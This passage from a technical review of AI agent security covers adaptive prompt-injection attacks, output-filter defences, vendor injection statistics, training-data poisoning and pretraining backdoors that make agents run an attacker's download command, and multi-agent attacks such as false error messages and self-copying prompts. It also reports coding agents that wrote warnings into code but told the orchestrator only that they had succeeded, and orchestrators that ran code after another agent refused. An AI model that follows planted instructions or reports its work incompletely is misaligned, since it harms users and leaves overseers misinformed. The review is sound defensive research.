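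Within ten rounds, the adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 91.87% of the time across ten defence set-ups for computer-use agents, and 91.99% across 11 set-ups for browser-use agents. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the final step, for example by requesting the file or typing something into the login page. However, any text typed into the fake login page counted, and the passwords were invented, so the figures don't show that agents would have given away real ones. Successful pages also worked on other agents without further changes, so an attacker can practise on one agent and attack another.

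These pop-ups fit the idea of prompt injection only loosely, because none of them contains an instruction to disobey anyone, and many people would click on them too. Training a model to ignore commands in web pages won't help much if the page contains only a button marked "Continue".

### A filter that held

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, found a defence that their adaptive attacker could not break. They put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and had a second model try to extract the secrets. The attacker sent ten messages per round, scored the replies and built the next round from the most successful messages. It made more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations, one of which had no defence.

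Five defences failed, each in a different round. Screening the user's messages for signs of injection failed in round 39, and security rules in the prompt failed in round 49. Marking the user's text as data lasted until round 84, telling the model to rank its instructions by priority lasted until round 247, and placing the security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted until round 277. Each number comes from a single campaign, so the order could easily change in a rerun.

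In each campaign, the attacker got nothing or a few harmless phrases for a long time, then got nearly everything in a single round. Deep and colleagues also ran separate campaigns of only 25 rounds. None of the five defences broke completely in those, but all had started to leak, and the worst leak scored 0.7 out of 1.

The defence that worked was an output filter, ordinary code that blocks any reply containing part of the system prompt. Nothing leaked when it was used, either alone or with the other defences. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks in total, but they describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.

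The score of zero is limited evidence that the filter prevents leaks, because the filter and the scoring program check for almost the same thing. The filter blocks replies that contain pieces of the system prompt, and the scorer counts a leak only when it finds a secret, the chatbot's name or a run of at least seven words from the prompt. A reply that spelled a secret backwards would get past the filter and also score zero.

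The claim that every defence relying on the model "eventually broke" is also too strong. When Deep and colleagues combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.10, and leaking a single secret would have scored 0.30, so no attack obtained a secret. The lead authors work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such safeguards, and the paper recommends those tools.

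The filter worked because no argument can change the result of a text comparison, however well it persuades the model. This is harder to apply to an agent's actions. Deep and colleagues measured leaked secrets rather than hijacked tool calls, in a chat where the attacker was the user. An operator can list the secrets in advance, but nobody can list every harmful install command. A rule that blocks all new dependencies comes close to covering them all, but it also blocks the useful ones.

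### What the developers report

Companies that build the leading models now publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports released with their models. Many of the attacks come from public competitions. An early competition, HackAPrompt, collected more than 600,000 hostile prompts, according to Deep and colleagues. The security firm Gray Swan runs competitions on indirect injection and turns the attacks into a benchmark that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

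OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,810 attacks on coding, computer-use and tool-using agents. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeds an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated test of indirect injection, the share of queries handled safely rose to 99.79% with Astra, from 96.23%, so failures fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

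OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used the same attacker in its in-house test. A model should do well against the kind of attacker it trained with, so the Gray Swan result is better evidence. But Gray Swan's attacks date from competitions in early 2026, before Astra came out, so nobody could have tailored them to Astra's weaknesses.

Anthropic's latest model is Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it resists prompt injection better than Opus 5. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test reported, but that in some circumstances it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

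Attackers targeting Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, according to the passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

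Anthropic also tests agents that use a web browser, and the results depend heavily on safeguards outside the main model. With Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. For Opus 5, The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a 3.7% attack success rate without safeguards and no successful attacks in 129 scenarios with them. The safeguards scan the model's inputs for injections, and a separate classifier reviews risky actions before they run.

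The Decoder's headline about the second result, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is premature. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do, which they aren't, seeing no successes in them would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. The safeguards also include the kind of classifier that Nasr and colleagues beat by adapting to it. Anthropic's safeguards may well be better than the ones that study tested, but finding out would take an attacker who has time to study them.

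An earlier Anthropic test gave the attacker a little more freedom, using a program that tried and combined many techniques already known to work. Anthropic reports that, against Opus 4.5 in the Chrome browser, the program succeeded in 8.0% of attempts on the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards, which hardly helped, and 1.4% with improved ones.

### From one attempt to many

An attack that rarely works on the first attempt can still be likely to succeed if the attacker can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong attack from Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

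If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have been

1 − 0.953¹⁰ = 38% after ten attempts, and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ = 99% after 100.

The measured rates rise more slowly, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

The same formula gives a rough estimate for the triage agent. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt, 50 hostile bug reports would have about a 10% chance of at least one success, or somewhat less if attempts tend to fail together. For Opus 4.5, the formula gives 91%. But the calculation assumes that the attacker draws on old attacks and never revises them.

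### Why the figures can't be ranked

OpenAI and Anthropic ran different tests, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% don't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust. Both figures are for 15 attempts on a benchmark from the same firm, but OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, whereas Anthropic's comparison used 1,130 after removing duplicates. Attackers beat GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% of the time in OpenAI's card and 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's. OpenAI also describes the version of Astra it tested as having safeguards enabled.

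Sol's failure rate varied widely between two other tests. It failed 3.77% of queries in OpenAI's automated test. In the second test, an agent on a browsing task finds a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra in none.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What the percentage counts | Attacker's success |
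|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated indirect injections | Individual queries | 3.77% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, in Anthropic's card | At least one success within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, in OpenAI's card | At least one success within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| OpenAI's message board | Runs in which the model followed the instructions | 52% |

These numbers are all correct, and a company could quote any of them as the model's injection rate. Browser results can also be reported as different rates. VentureBeat distinguishes the share of attempts that succeed from the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios and succeeds once in each of 20 scenarios, the first rate is 2% and the second is 20%.

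Comparisons within one company's test are more reliable, because the attacks and the scoring are usually the same for every model. They support the claim that newer models resist known injections much better than those of a year ago, but they don't show how the newest models would do against attackers like those in Nasr and colleagues' work, who design attacks around a specific defence and keep trying until one succeeds.

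## Experiments on poisoning an agent's training data

An attacker who plants text in a bug report has to trick the model each time. Poisoning the training data instead teaches the model to do what the attacker wants whenever a trigger appears. Researchers have repeatedly built such models in the lab, including agents that run an attacker's commands. It is much less clear whether an outsider could poison a model that a large company trains.

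### How a model learns a backdoor

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more likely. Suppose a few hundred documents contain an odd three-word phrase, always followed by gibberish. Learning that gibberish follows the phrase helps the model predict these documents. The phrase appears almost nowhere else, so learning this doesn't make the model worse at predicting other text, and training on other text does little to undo it.

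Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because testers' questions don't contain the trigger phrase, so the model answers them normally. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, compared a poisoned model with the clean original on eight standard benchmarks, and the scores never differed by more than one percentage point. Trying phrases at random is also unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases.

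### Why 250 documents were enough

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share soon becomes more text than an outsider could plausibly write. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found efficient. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they trained three models at each of three doses of poison (100, 250 and 500 documents), for a total of 72 models.

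Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it ordinary text with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of what it wrote next. They considered an increase of 50 enough to make the text noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

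The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the whole dose was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, and the 420,000 poisoned tokens made up 0.00016% of them. The same number of poisoned tokens made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger one. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the extra clean text.

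The minimum number of poisoned documents is best described as near-constant across model sizes, not constant. The researchers tried only three doses, so the minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, and it could differ between model sizes without the difference appearing in the results. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also reports experiments in which a model's sensitivity to poison changed with its size and with how far its training had progressed.

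Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when a trigger appeared. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make this work more than 80% of the time, whether the full set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A company that fine-tunes its own agent may well collect data on this scale, and contractors or outside suppliers may provide some of it.

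The main result on pretraining (the original training on a huge body of text) is still weak evidence about hijacking an agent. Producing gibberish is simple to learn and wouldn't help anyone publish a bad release. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. The largest model in the experiment was also far smaller than the leading ones.

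Later training might also remove the backdoor. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. As a stand-in for safety training, they then trained the model to answer German questions in English, which cut the attack success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 such examples cut the success rate below 30%. The test favoured the defender, who knew which behaviour to train against, but companies do know many of the behaviours they want to prevent. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic training from start to finish.

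### Getting text into the training data

An outsider who can't add files to a company's dataset can still change web pages that the company will later copy. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the methods from that study. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys one of them can serve different content to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. An attacker can also edit a widely used source such as Wikipedia. Editors may soon undo the change, but it only has to last until somebody copies the page. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma,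 a public training dataset.

Graf and colleagues looked at a humbler method, which is to post comments under other people's articles. They estimated the chance that a comment would reach the training data in three steps. In a sample of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had a comment section. Software that extracts the text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filters for length, language and quality then let through 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying these gives

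0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which a modest spam operation could manage.

The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers replaced comments in stored copies of pages, so no moderator or spam filter could delete them. Their comments also averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain about 9,400 words, a small fraction of the 420,000 tokens in Souly's dose. An attacker may therefore need far more than 250 comments. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

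Graf and colleagues tested whether such comments would change a model by training small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models came to favour that company too. Fine-tuning on clean data then removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in one with 709 million.

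### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, came much closer to an attack on an agent. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models in the usual way on clean data, using examples of good behaviour, comparisons of better and worse answers, and rewards for completing command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and executes it. The attacker could then change the script at any time without altering the model again.

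The researchers wrote the poison in two styles. Some documents were fake conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and replies with the command. Others were ordinary technical prose, such as commit messages and operator instructions, stating that the trigger calls for the command. The technical prose worked at least as well as the fake conversations in every comparison, and usually much better. It is also harder to filter out because it has no chat formatting.

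They tried two triggers as well. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular AI company. These are the results for the prose documents, which made up 0.1% of the training data:

| Model size (parameters) | Attack success with a file path | Attack success with rare characters |
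|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The percentages count prompts on which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, not the share of attempts that succeeded. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would correspond to a success rate of only about 8% per attempt. Even that rate is serious for a company whose agents run all day.

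An outsider who wants to activate a poisoned model in the software pipeline with a rare trigger still has to get the trigger past the triage agent. With the file-path trigger, a coding agent at the targeted company could encounter the path during its normal work, without any outsider contacting the pipeline.

Testing would probably not have found the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. Even testing with the right trigger could have missed the backdoor if done too early. The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It became effective once clean fine-tuning taught the model that format.

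Hu and colleagues' 0.1% share of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly's 250 documents. They still saw some successes with the largest model at a share of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly's dose. Those successes came from a single training run, and the success rate was far below 92.7%. It is unknown whether a model hundreds of times larger would need more poison or less.

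The effect Graf measured, a preference for Boeing, shrank as models grew, whereas the effect Hu measured, a command that appears only with its trigger, became stronger. This may be because the preference can show up in many ordinary answers, which gives clean fine-tuning a chance to change it, while the command never comes up in clean training. But the two teams also used different models, doses and measures.

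### Poisoning the examples that agents copy

Developers often teach a small "student" model to act as an agent by fine-tuning it on recordings of a stronger "teacher" model doing thousands of tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) attacked this process in three places. They used two simulated environments. In τ-Bench, an agent serves a shop's customers with tools for looking up and changing orders, and in WebArena, it uses websites. An attack succeeded if the agent sent private information to the attacker's server.

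| Where the attacker gets in | Environment | Poison | Tasks in which the agent leaked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings supplied to the developer | τ-Bench | 100 examples (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Recordings supplied to the developer | WebArena | 454 examples (1%) | 99.1% |
| A base model that the developer downloads | τ-Bench | 50% of the attacker's own training set | Above 90% after clean fine-tuning |
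| A base model that the developer downloads | WebArena | 25% of the attacker's own training set | 100% after clean fine-tuning |
| Pages or tools that the teacher uses | τ-Bench | 200 examples (5%) | 100% |
| Pages or tools that the teacher uses | WebArena | 1,242 examples (2.3%) | 91.7% |

Boisvert and colleagues summarise the leak rate as over 80%. Most individual results were higher, but a 3-billion-parameter student leaked data in only 47% of tasks at the 5% dose. Larger students, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all leaked data in more than 99% of tasks.

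When the attacker supplied recordings directly, the attack worked reliably only above a sharp threshold. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned recordings had no effect, 80 worked 1% of the time, and 100 worked 97% of the time. A small contributor to a shared dataset could provide 100 recordings.

Like a software package, a downloaded base model is a dependency that someone else made and the developer builds on. It is harder to check, because a developer can read a package's code but nobody can spot a backdoor by reading billions of parameters. An attacker who publishes the model can also poison as much of its training data as they like, so doses of 25% and 50% are plausible here. In the experiments, the backdoor survived fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, including a clean version of the web data the attacker had poisoned.

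Poisoning the environment requires the least access. The attacker plants an injection on a web page or in a tool's output and waits for the teacher to read it. If the teacher follows the injection, the recording shows an agent reading the planted text and leaking data. The developer trains the student on this recording along with the rest, and the student learns to do the same. The injection would otherwise have affected only one session, but training stores its effect in the student's parameters.

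The student's trigger is the same planted text that fooled the teacher, so Boisvert and colleagues tested whether it already worked on the student as a prompt injection before the poisoned fine-tuning. It worked in 17% of tasks on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. After fine-tuning, those rates rose to 100% and 91.7%. The student had become much more vulnerable to this text, but the comparison doesn't show whether it was also more vulnerable to other injections.

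Suppose the software company records its coding agent's work to train a cheaper replacement. The agent reads the hostile forum post, installs the attacker's helper package and fixes the bug. If the company keeps every recording in which the bug was fixed, it will keep this one. Two other models checked Boisvert's web recordings. One identified the task each recording showed, the other judged the recording's quality, and 1,242 poisoned examples passed both checks.

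The teacher in the web experiment was Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. A newer teacher would probably follow fewer injections and so produce fewer poisoned recordings. But the attacker doesn't need a high success rate if the developer collects tens of thousands of recordings and a few hundred poisoned ones are enough.

### Looking for a backdoor

Judged by task success, the poisoned agents looked good. On τ-Bench, fine-tuning on the poisoned environment data raised the student's task success from 22.6% to 43.8%. Most of the recordings were good training examples, and the agent could leak a customer's details and still complete the order. After three rounds of further training that rewarded it for completing clean tasks, a poisoned agent completed 45.3% of them instead of 35.4%, but it still leaked data 99.6% of the time when triggered.

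Boisvert and colleagues also ran four guardrail models over the training data. The highest detection rate in either environment was 7.8% for recordings that the attacker had supplied directly. The guardrail with that rate also flagged 51.8% of clean τ-Bench recordings, apparently because customer service involves addresses and card numbers. Sending data to an outside server is often legitimate, so a guardrail that checks one step at a time can't easily determine whether the user wanted it.

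One guardrail, AprielGuard, did much better on the poisoned web environment, probably because those recordings contained the injection itself. It flagged 69.3% of the poisoned examples and none of the clean ones, which would have left about 380 poisoned examples in the training data. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned the web data directly, the attack's success rate first rose above zero at 225 examples, and the attack succeeded almost every time at 454. They argue that 380 is still enough because it exceeds 225, but a filter that removes two-thirds of the poison might still make a real difference, and it would cost the developer little to run.

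A method called Watch the Weights compares a fine-tuned model with its base and flags tasks that make unusual use of the changes. It caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of clean tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena, so a developer could not rely on it to tell triggered tasks from clean ones. It raised so many false alarms because the clean examples used to calibrate it differed too much from the agent's tasks.

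Detecting poisoning from an agent's behaviour may also require a detector built for the particular model. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, trained detectors on the timing and order of agents' actions. The detectors were 92.7% accurate on the model they were trained on and 49.2% accurate on other models, which is no better than chance. A detector that also received the identity of the model, one of six, was 90.6% accurate. These figures are weak evidence about poisoned models, because Sanna simulated poisoning by putting malicious examples in the context window instead of training the models on them.

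Attackers are constrained in their choice of trigger because some work much better than others. In Boisvert's web experiment with a 5% dose, a trigger of readable text worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for one made of random-looking identifiers. Hu's file paths also worked better than rare characters. This constraint does little to help defenders, since a person checking the data is also more likely to overlook readable triggers.

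### Trying to remove one

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known study of persistence, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned Anthropic models to misbehave when a trigger appeared and then gave them safety training. Some of the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against deliberately hostile inputs, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). Training against hostile inputs may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Souly and colleagues add that the larger models kept their backdoors more often, and that supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour was the most effective way to remove them.

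Huang and colleagues tested a defense for cases where the defender suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger, so can't train against it directly. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. The defender hopes the model handles both backdoors in a similar way, so that changing the second disrupts the first.

They ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in an environment derived from AgentDojo. The original backdoors made the agent do things such as transfer money or delete files when, for example, the user was in a certain city or wrote in a certain language. In 15 experiments, the second backdoor failed to install. In the other 100, installing it had these effects on the original:

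- 56 stopped working
- 19 changed, so that the model typically still recognised the old trigger but no longer did what the attacker had chosen
- 10 partly survived
- 15 remained active

In some of the 19 changed cases, the old trigger set off the defender's backdoor instead. That isn't safe either, because the defender's backdoors in these experiments also did harmful things.

Huang and colleagues report that training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed almost all the original backdoors that had survived. Of the 40 runs they describe in detail, 35 ended with the original attack succeeding less than 5% of the time. Those 40 runs overrepresent cases where the original backdoor had not fully persisted, so they are an easier test than 40 intact backdoors would have been.

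This is still far better than Boisvert's result, where ordinary clean fine-tuning left more than 90% of the attack intact. Clean examples don't contain triggers of any kind, so training on them probably doesn't change how the model responds to triggers, whereas installing and removing a backdoor does.

The treatment may work less well against a real attacker. In Huang's experiments, the attacker's and defender's training examples followed the same pattern, in which the model announced that it had detected a trigger before acting. A real attacker has no reason to include the announcement, and without it in both sets of examples, the two backdoors might interfere with each other less. An attacker could also compare backdoors made with different teacher models and keep the one that lasts. When Huang and colleagues used a different teacher model to produce the original poisoned examples, four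 of five backdoors that had survived the second installation no longer did.

Installing several backdoors in the same model also helps the attacker. When a model had two to four of the attacker's backdoors, adding the defender's new backdoor erased only 36% of them. In a follow-up test, the defender then trained the model to ignore the new trigger, which cleared 19 of 21.

The hardest problem for a defender is knowing whether the backdoor has been removed. Huang and colleagues could check because they had chosen the original trigger. A company that downloaded a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger, and until it appears, a model that still has the backdoor behaves as normally as one that doesn't. Starting again from a trustworthy base model is safer if one is available.

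### What a real case would have to show

These experiments used models that researchers had trained or fine-tuned for the purpose. Souly, Graf, Hu and their colleagues all mixed the poison into datasets they controlled. Their work gives evidence for separate parts of an attack: planted comments could get through the filters, a small number of documents can teach a model a backdoor, and a backdoor from pretraining can survive until the model becomes an agent. None of them changed live web pages and then found the effect in a publicly used model.

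Confirming such a case would be difficult. Investigators would need to find a trigger that reliably changes the model's behaviour, and documents in the training data that teach the same association. An odd answer from a deployed model isn't enough, since models also repeat mistakes that nobody planted. Ideally, investigators would also train a copy without those documents and check that the behaviour disappears. Anyone can test a suspected trigger on a model whose parameters are public, but usually only the developer can search the training data, and few organisations could afford to retrain a large model.

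Outsiders can download a malicious package, read its code and publish what they find. A poisoned model could be in use for years without anyone outside the developer being able to inspect it this way, so the number of publicly confirmed cases is a poor guide to how often attackers have tried to poison models.

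## Experiments on spread from one agent to the rest

A poisoned model gives the attacker a foothold in every agent that runs on it. An attacker who has fooled only one agent still has to influence the others, and researchers have built laboratory pipelines to study how this can happen.

Planted text can spread by telling each agent to repeat it, so that the next agent reads the same instruction. In control-flow hijacking, the planted text imitates a status report or an error message, and the system responds by giving the attacker's file to an agent that can run it. Agents can also pass on corrupted results, such as a false claim that all the tests passed. These results can do damage without containing any instruction, because later agents rely on them.

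Some experiments found, as expected, that extra steps lowered the attacker's odds of success, but others found that a pipeline carried out attacks its model refused when a user asked for them directly.

### A false error message

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, exploited the way agents recover from errors. In their simplest attack, a user asks a multi-agent system to show the contents of a file. The orchestrator gives the job to a file-reading agent, which opens the file and finds what looks like a security error saying the file can't be viewed without running it as a Python program. The agent reports this to the orchestrator, which tells a code-running agent to run the file. The rest of the file is a program that gives the attacker control of the computer.

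This attack can work without any agent disobeying instructions. The file agent reports what it read, the orchestrator works around an obstacle, and the code agent does a job for the orchestrator. The attacker's request reaches the code agent looking like the orchestrator's own, which makes this a confused-deputy attack.

The researchers tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They tried three of AutoGen's methods for choosing the next agent. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that keeps a record of the task's progress, Selector has an orchestrator without that record, and Round Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. The researchers paired each of three styles of false error with each of two wordings of the user's request and ran each pairing ten times, so most combinations of system and model had 60 runs. The code-running agent wrote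 a harmless marker instead of running the malicious program.

In the main web test, a page got the system to download a file that then led to the malicious program. These are the shares of runs in which the system would have run that program:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Average of the rates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 67% |
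| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 70% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 49% |

Triedman and colleagues report averages of 45% to 64%, but averaging their rates for individual models gives 49% to 77%. They seem to have swapped AutoGen's averages for the web and local-file attacks.

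When a user directly asked a system running on GPT-4o to run malicious code, the system refused 72% of the time and never ran the code. With the false error, GPT-4o systems ran it in 58% to 90% of runs. Systems running on the Gemini models never refused a direct request and ran the code about 40% of the time, so the attack had fewer refusals to overcome.

The researchers also tried three ordinary injection templates from earlier work, which succeeded in 0% to 1% of runs. They conclude that control-flow hijacking is a different attack from indirect prompt injection. But the false error is also planted text, so it is probably better described as a prompt injection written for a multi-agent system. It invents a prerequisite, as some of Nasr and colleagues' attacks did. The comparison shows that this can work much better than older templates.

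The attack's success rate depended on its setup and its goal. With AutoGen, putting the false error and the malicious program on the same web page cut the success rate to about 20%. When Crew AI ran entirely on GPT-4o, the web attack took control of the computer 62% of the time but stole a user's personal data only 27% of the time, probably because the theft took more steps.

### When one agent refuses

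In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file agent then wrote some, adding a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it.

In a Crew AI run, the orchestrator recognised that running the file might be unsafe and looked for a safe way to read it. It created a dummy file to practise on, noticed that the dummy file wasn't what the user wanted, and then ran the attacker's file. In several other Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings in the code but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered the coding agent to run the code.

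Triedman and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so these cases show only that it can happen. It happens because a refusal ends one agent's turn but leaves the user's task unfinished, and the orchestrator's job is to find another way to finish it. A refusal would protect the pipeline better if it stopped the whole task, or at least if the warning always reached the orchestrator.

All four models date from 2024. Newer models resist known injections much better, but the tests showing this mostly use other kinds of text, so they don't show how a 2026 model would treat a false error. Multi-agent systems were still vulnerable more recently. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on a six-agent system succeeded 31.2% of the time before the researchers added defences.

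### Requests from another agent

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models. People often cite three of its figures, 41.2%, 52.9% and 82.4%, as evidence that models trust other agents too much. Each figure is a share of the 17 models, and each model's result is a single yes or no, so 82.4% is not the chance that an attack will work.

| How the malicious command reached the agent | Models that ran it | Share of the 17 models |
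|---|---|---|
| Directly, in the text of a request | 7 | 41.2% |
| In a document that the agent retrieved | 9 | 52.9% |
| From another agent that had retrieved the document | 14 | 82.4% |

Ten models refused the direct request, and eight of those ran the command when another agent passed it on. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 were among the eight. Gemini 2.5 Flash went the other way: it ran the command in both single-agent tests but not when another agent asked. (The count of seven may be one too high, because one table lists Llama 3 8B as vulnerable to the direct request and another lists it as resistant.)

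Lupinacci and colleagues argue that trust between agents was the only relevant difference between the tests, but the instructions differed too. In the direct test, they asked the model to check whether the text was malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe, which strongly hinted that the text might be malicious. In the multi-agent test, they told the second agent that other agents would call on it to complete operations. Some of the models may have responded to those instructions rather than to the sender's identity.

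A later version of the study makes the ranking look even weaker. It tested 18 models with six malicious prompts each and seems to count a model as vulnerable if any of the six worked. Seventeen models were vulnerable to a direct request, 15 to a retrieved document and all 18 to another agent. Another agent was still the most effective source, but its lead over the direct request had shrunk from 41 percentage points to about six, and retrieved documents had fallen to last place. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from trying too few prompts.

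### Instructions that copy themselves

A false error only has to mislead the system once, but in a long chain of agents, an attacker may need an instruction that survives several handovers.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, built chains in which the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and later agents planned, summarised, edited and wrote. The text they planted in the first agent's reading material told each agent to abandon its original instructions, listed a task for each kind of agent, provided a space for collecting data, and told the agent to include the whole text in its output. In an attack to steal records, for example, the document reader passed the text to a database agent, which copied the records into the space for data. A coding agent then wrote a program to send them to the attacker.

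For comparison, the researchers used a simpler injection that told the first agent to relay an order to the second. The second agent received the order but no instruction to pass it on.

When every agent could read the full message history, copying added little with GPT-4o, presumably because the agents could all read the original text anyway. The self-copying text spread scams, malicious links and false content about 14% more effectively than the simple text. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, copying made the attack about three times as effective. For data theft in longer chains, the simple text did slightly better, probably because each agent could also make mistakes reproducing the long prompt.

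When each agent saw only part of the history of messages between agents, the simple attack rarely got past the second agent, but the self-copying attack's success rate fell by only about 20%.

Lee and Tiwari also conclude that a stronger model can be more dangerous once an attacker controls it, because it copies the text accurately and carries out the tasks correctly. They say GPT-4o ignored 66% of self-copying attacks, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. Those seem to be percentages of failed attacks, since Triedman and colleagues put the overall success rate with GPT-4o at over 80%, which would be impossible if the model had ignored two-thirds of all attacks. So when an attack on GPT-4o failed, it was usually because the model ignored it, whereas attacks on GPT-3.5 more often failed through errors or inaction. The figures don't show that GPT-4o resisted more often.

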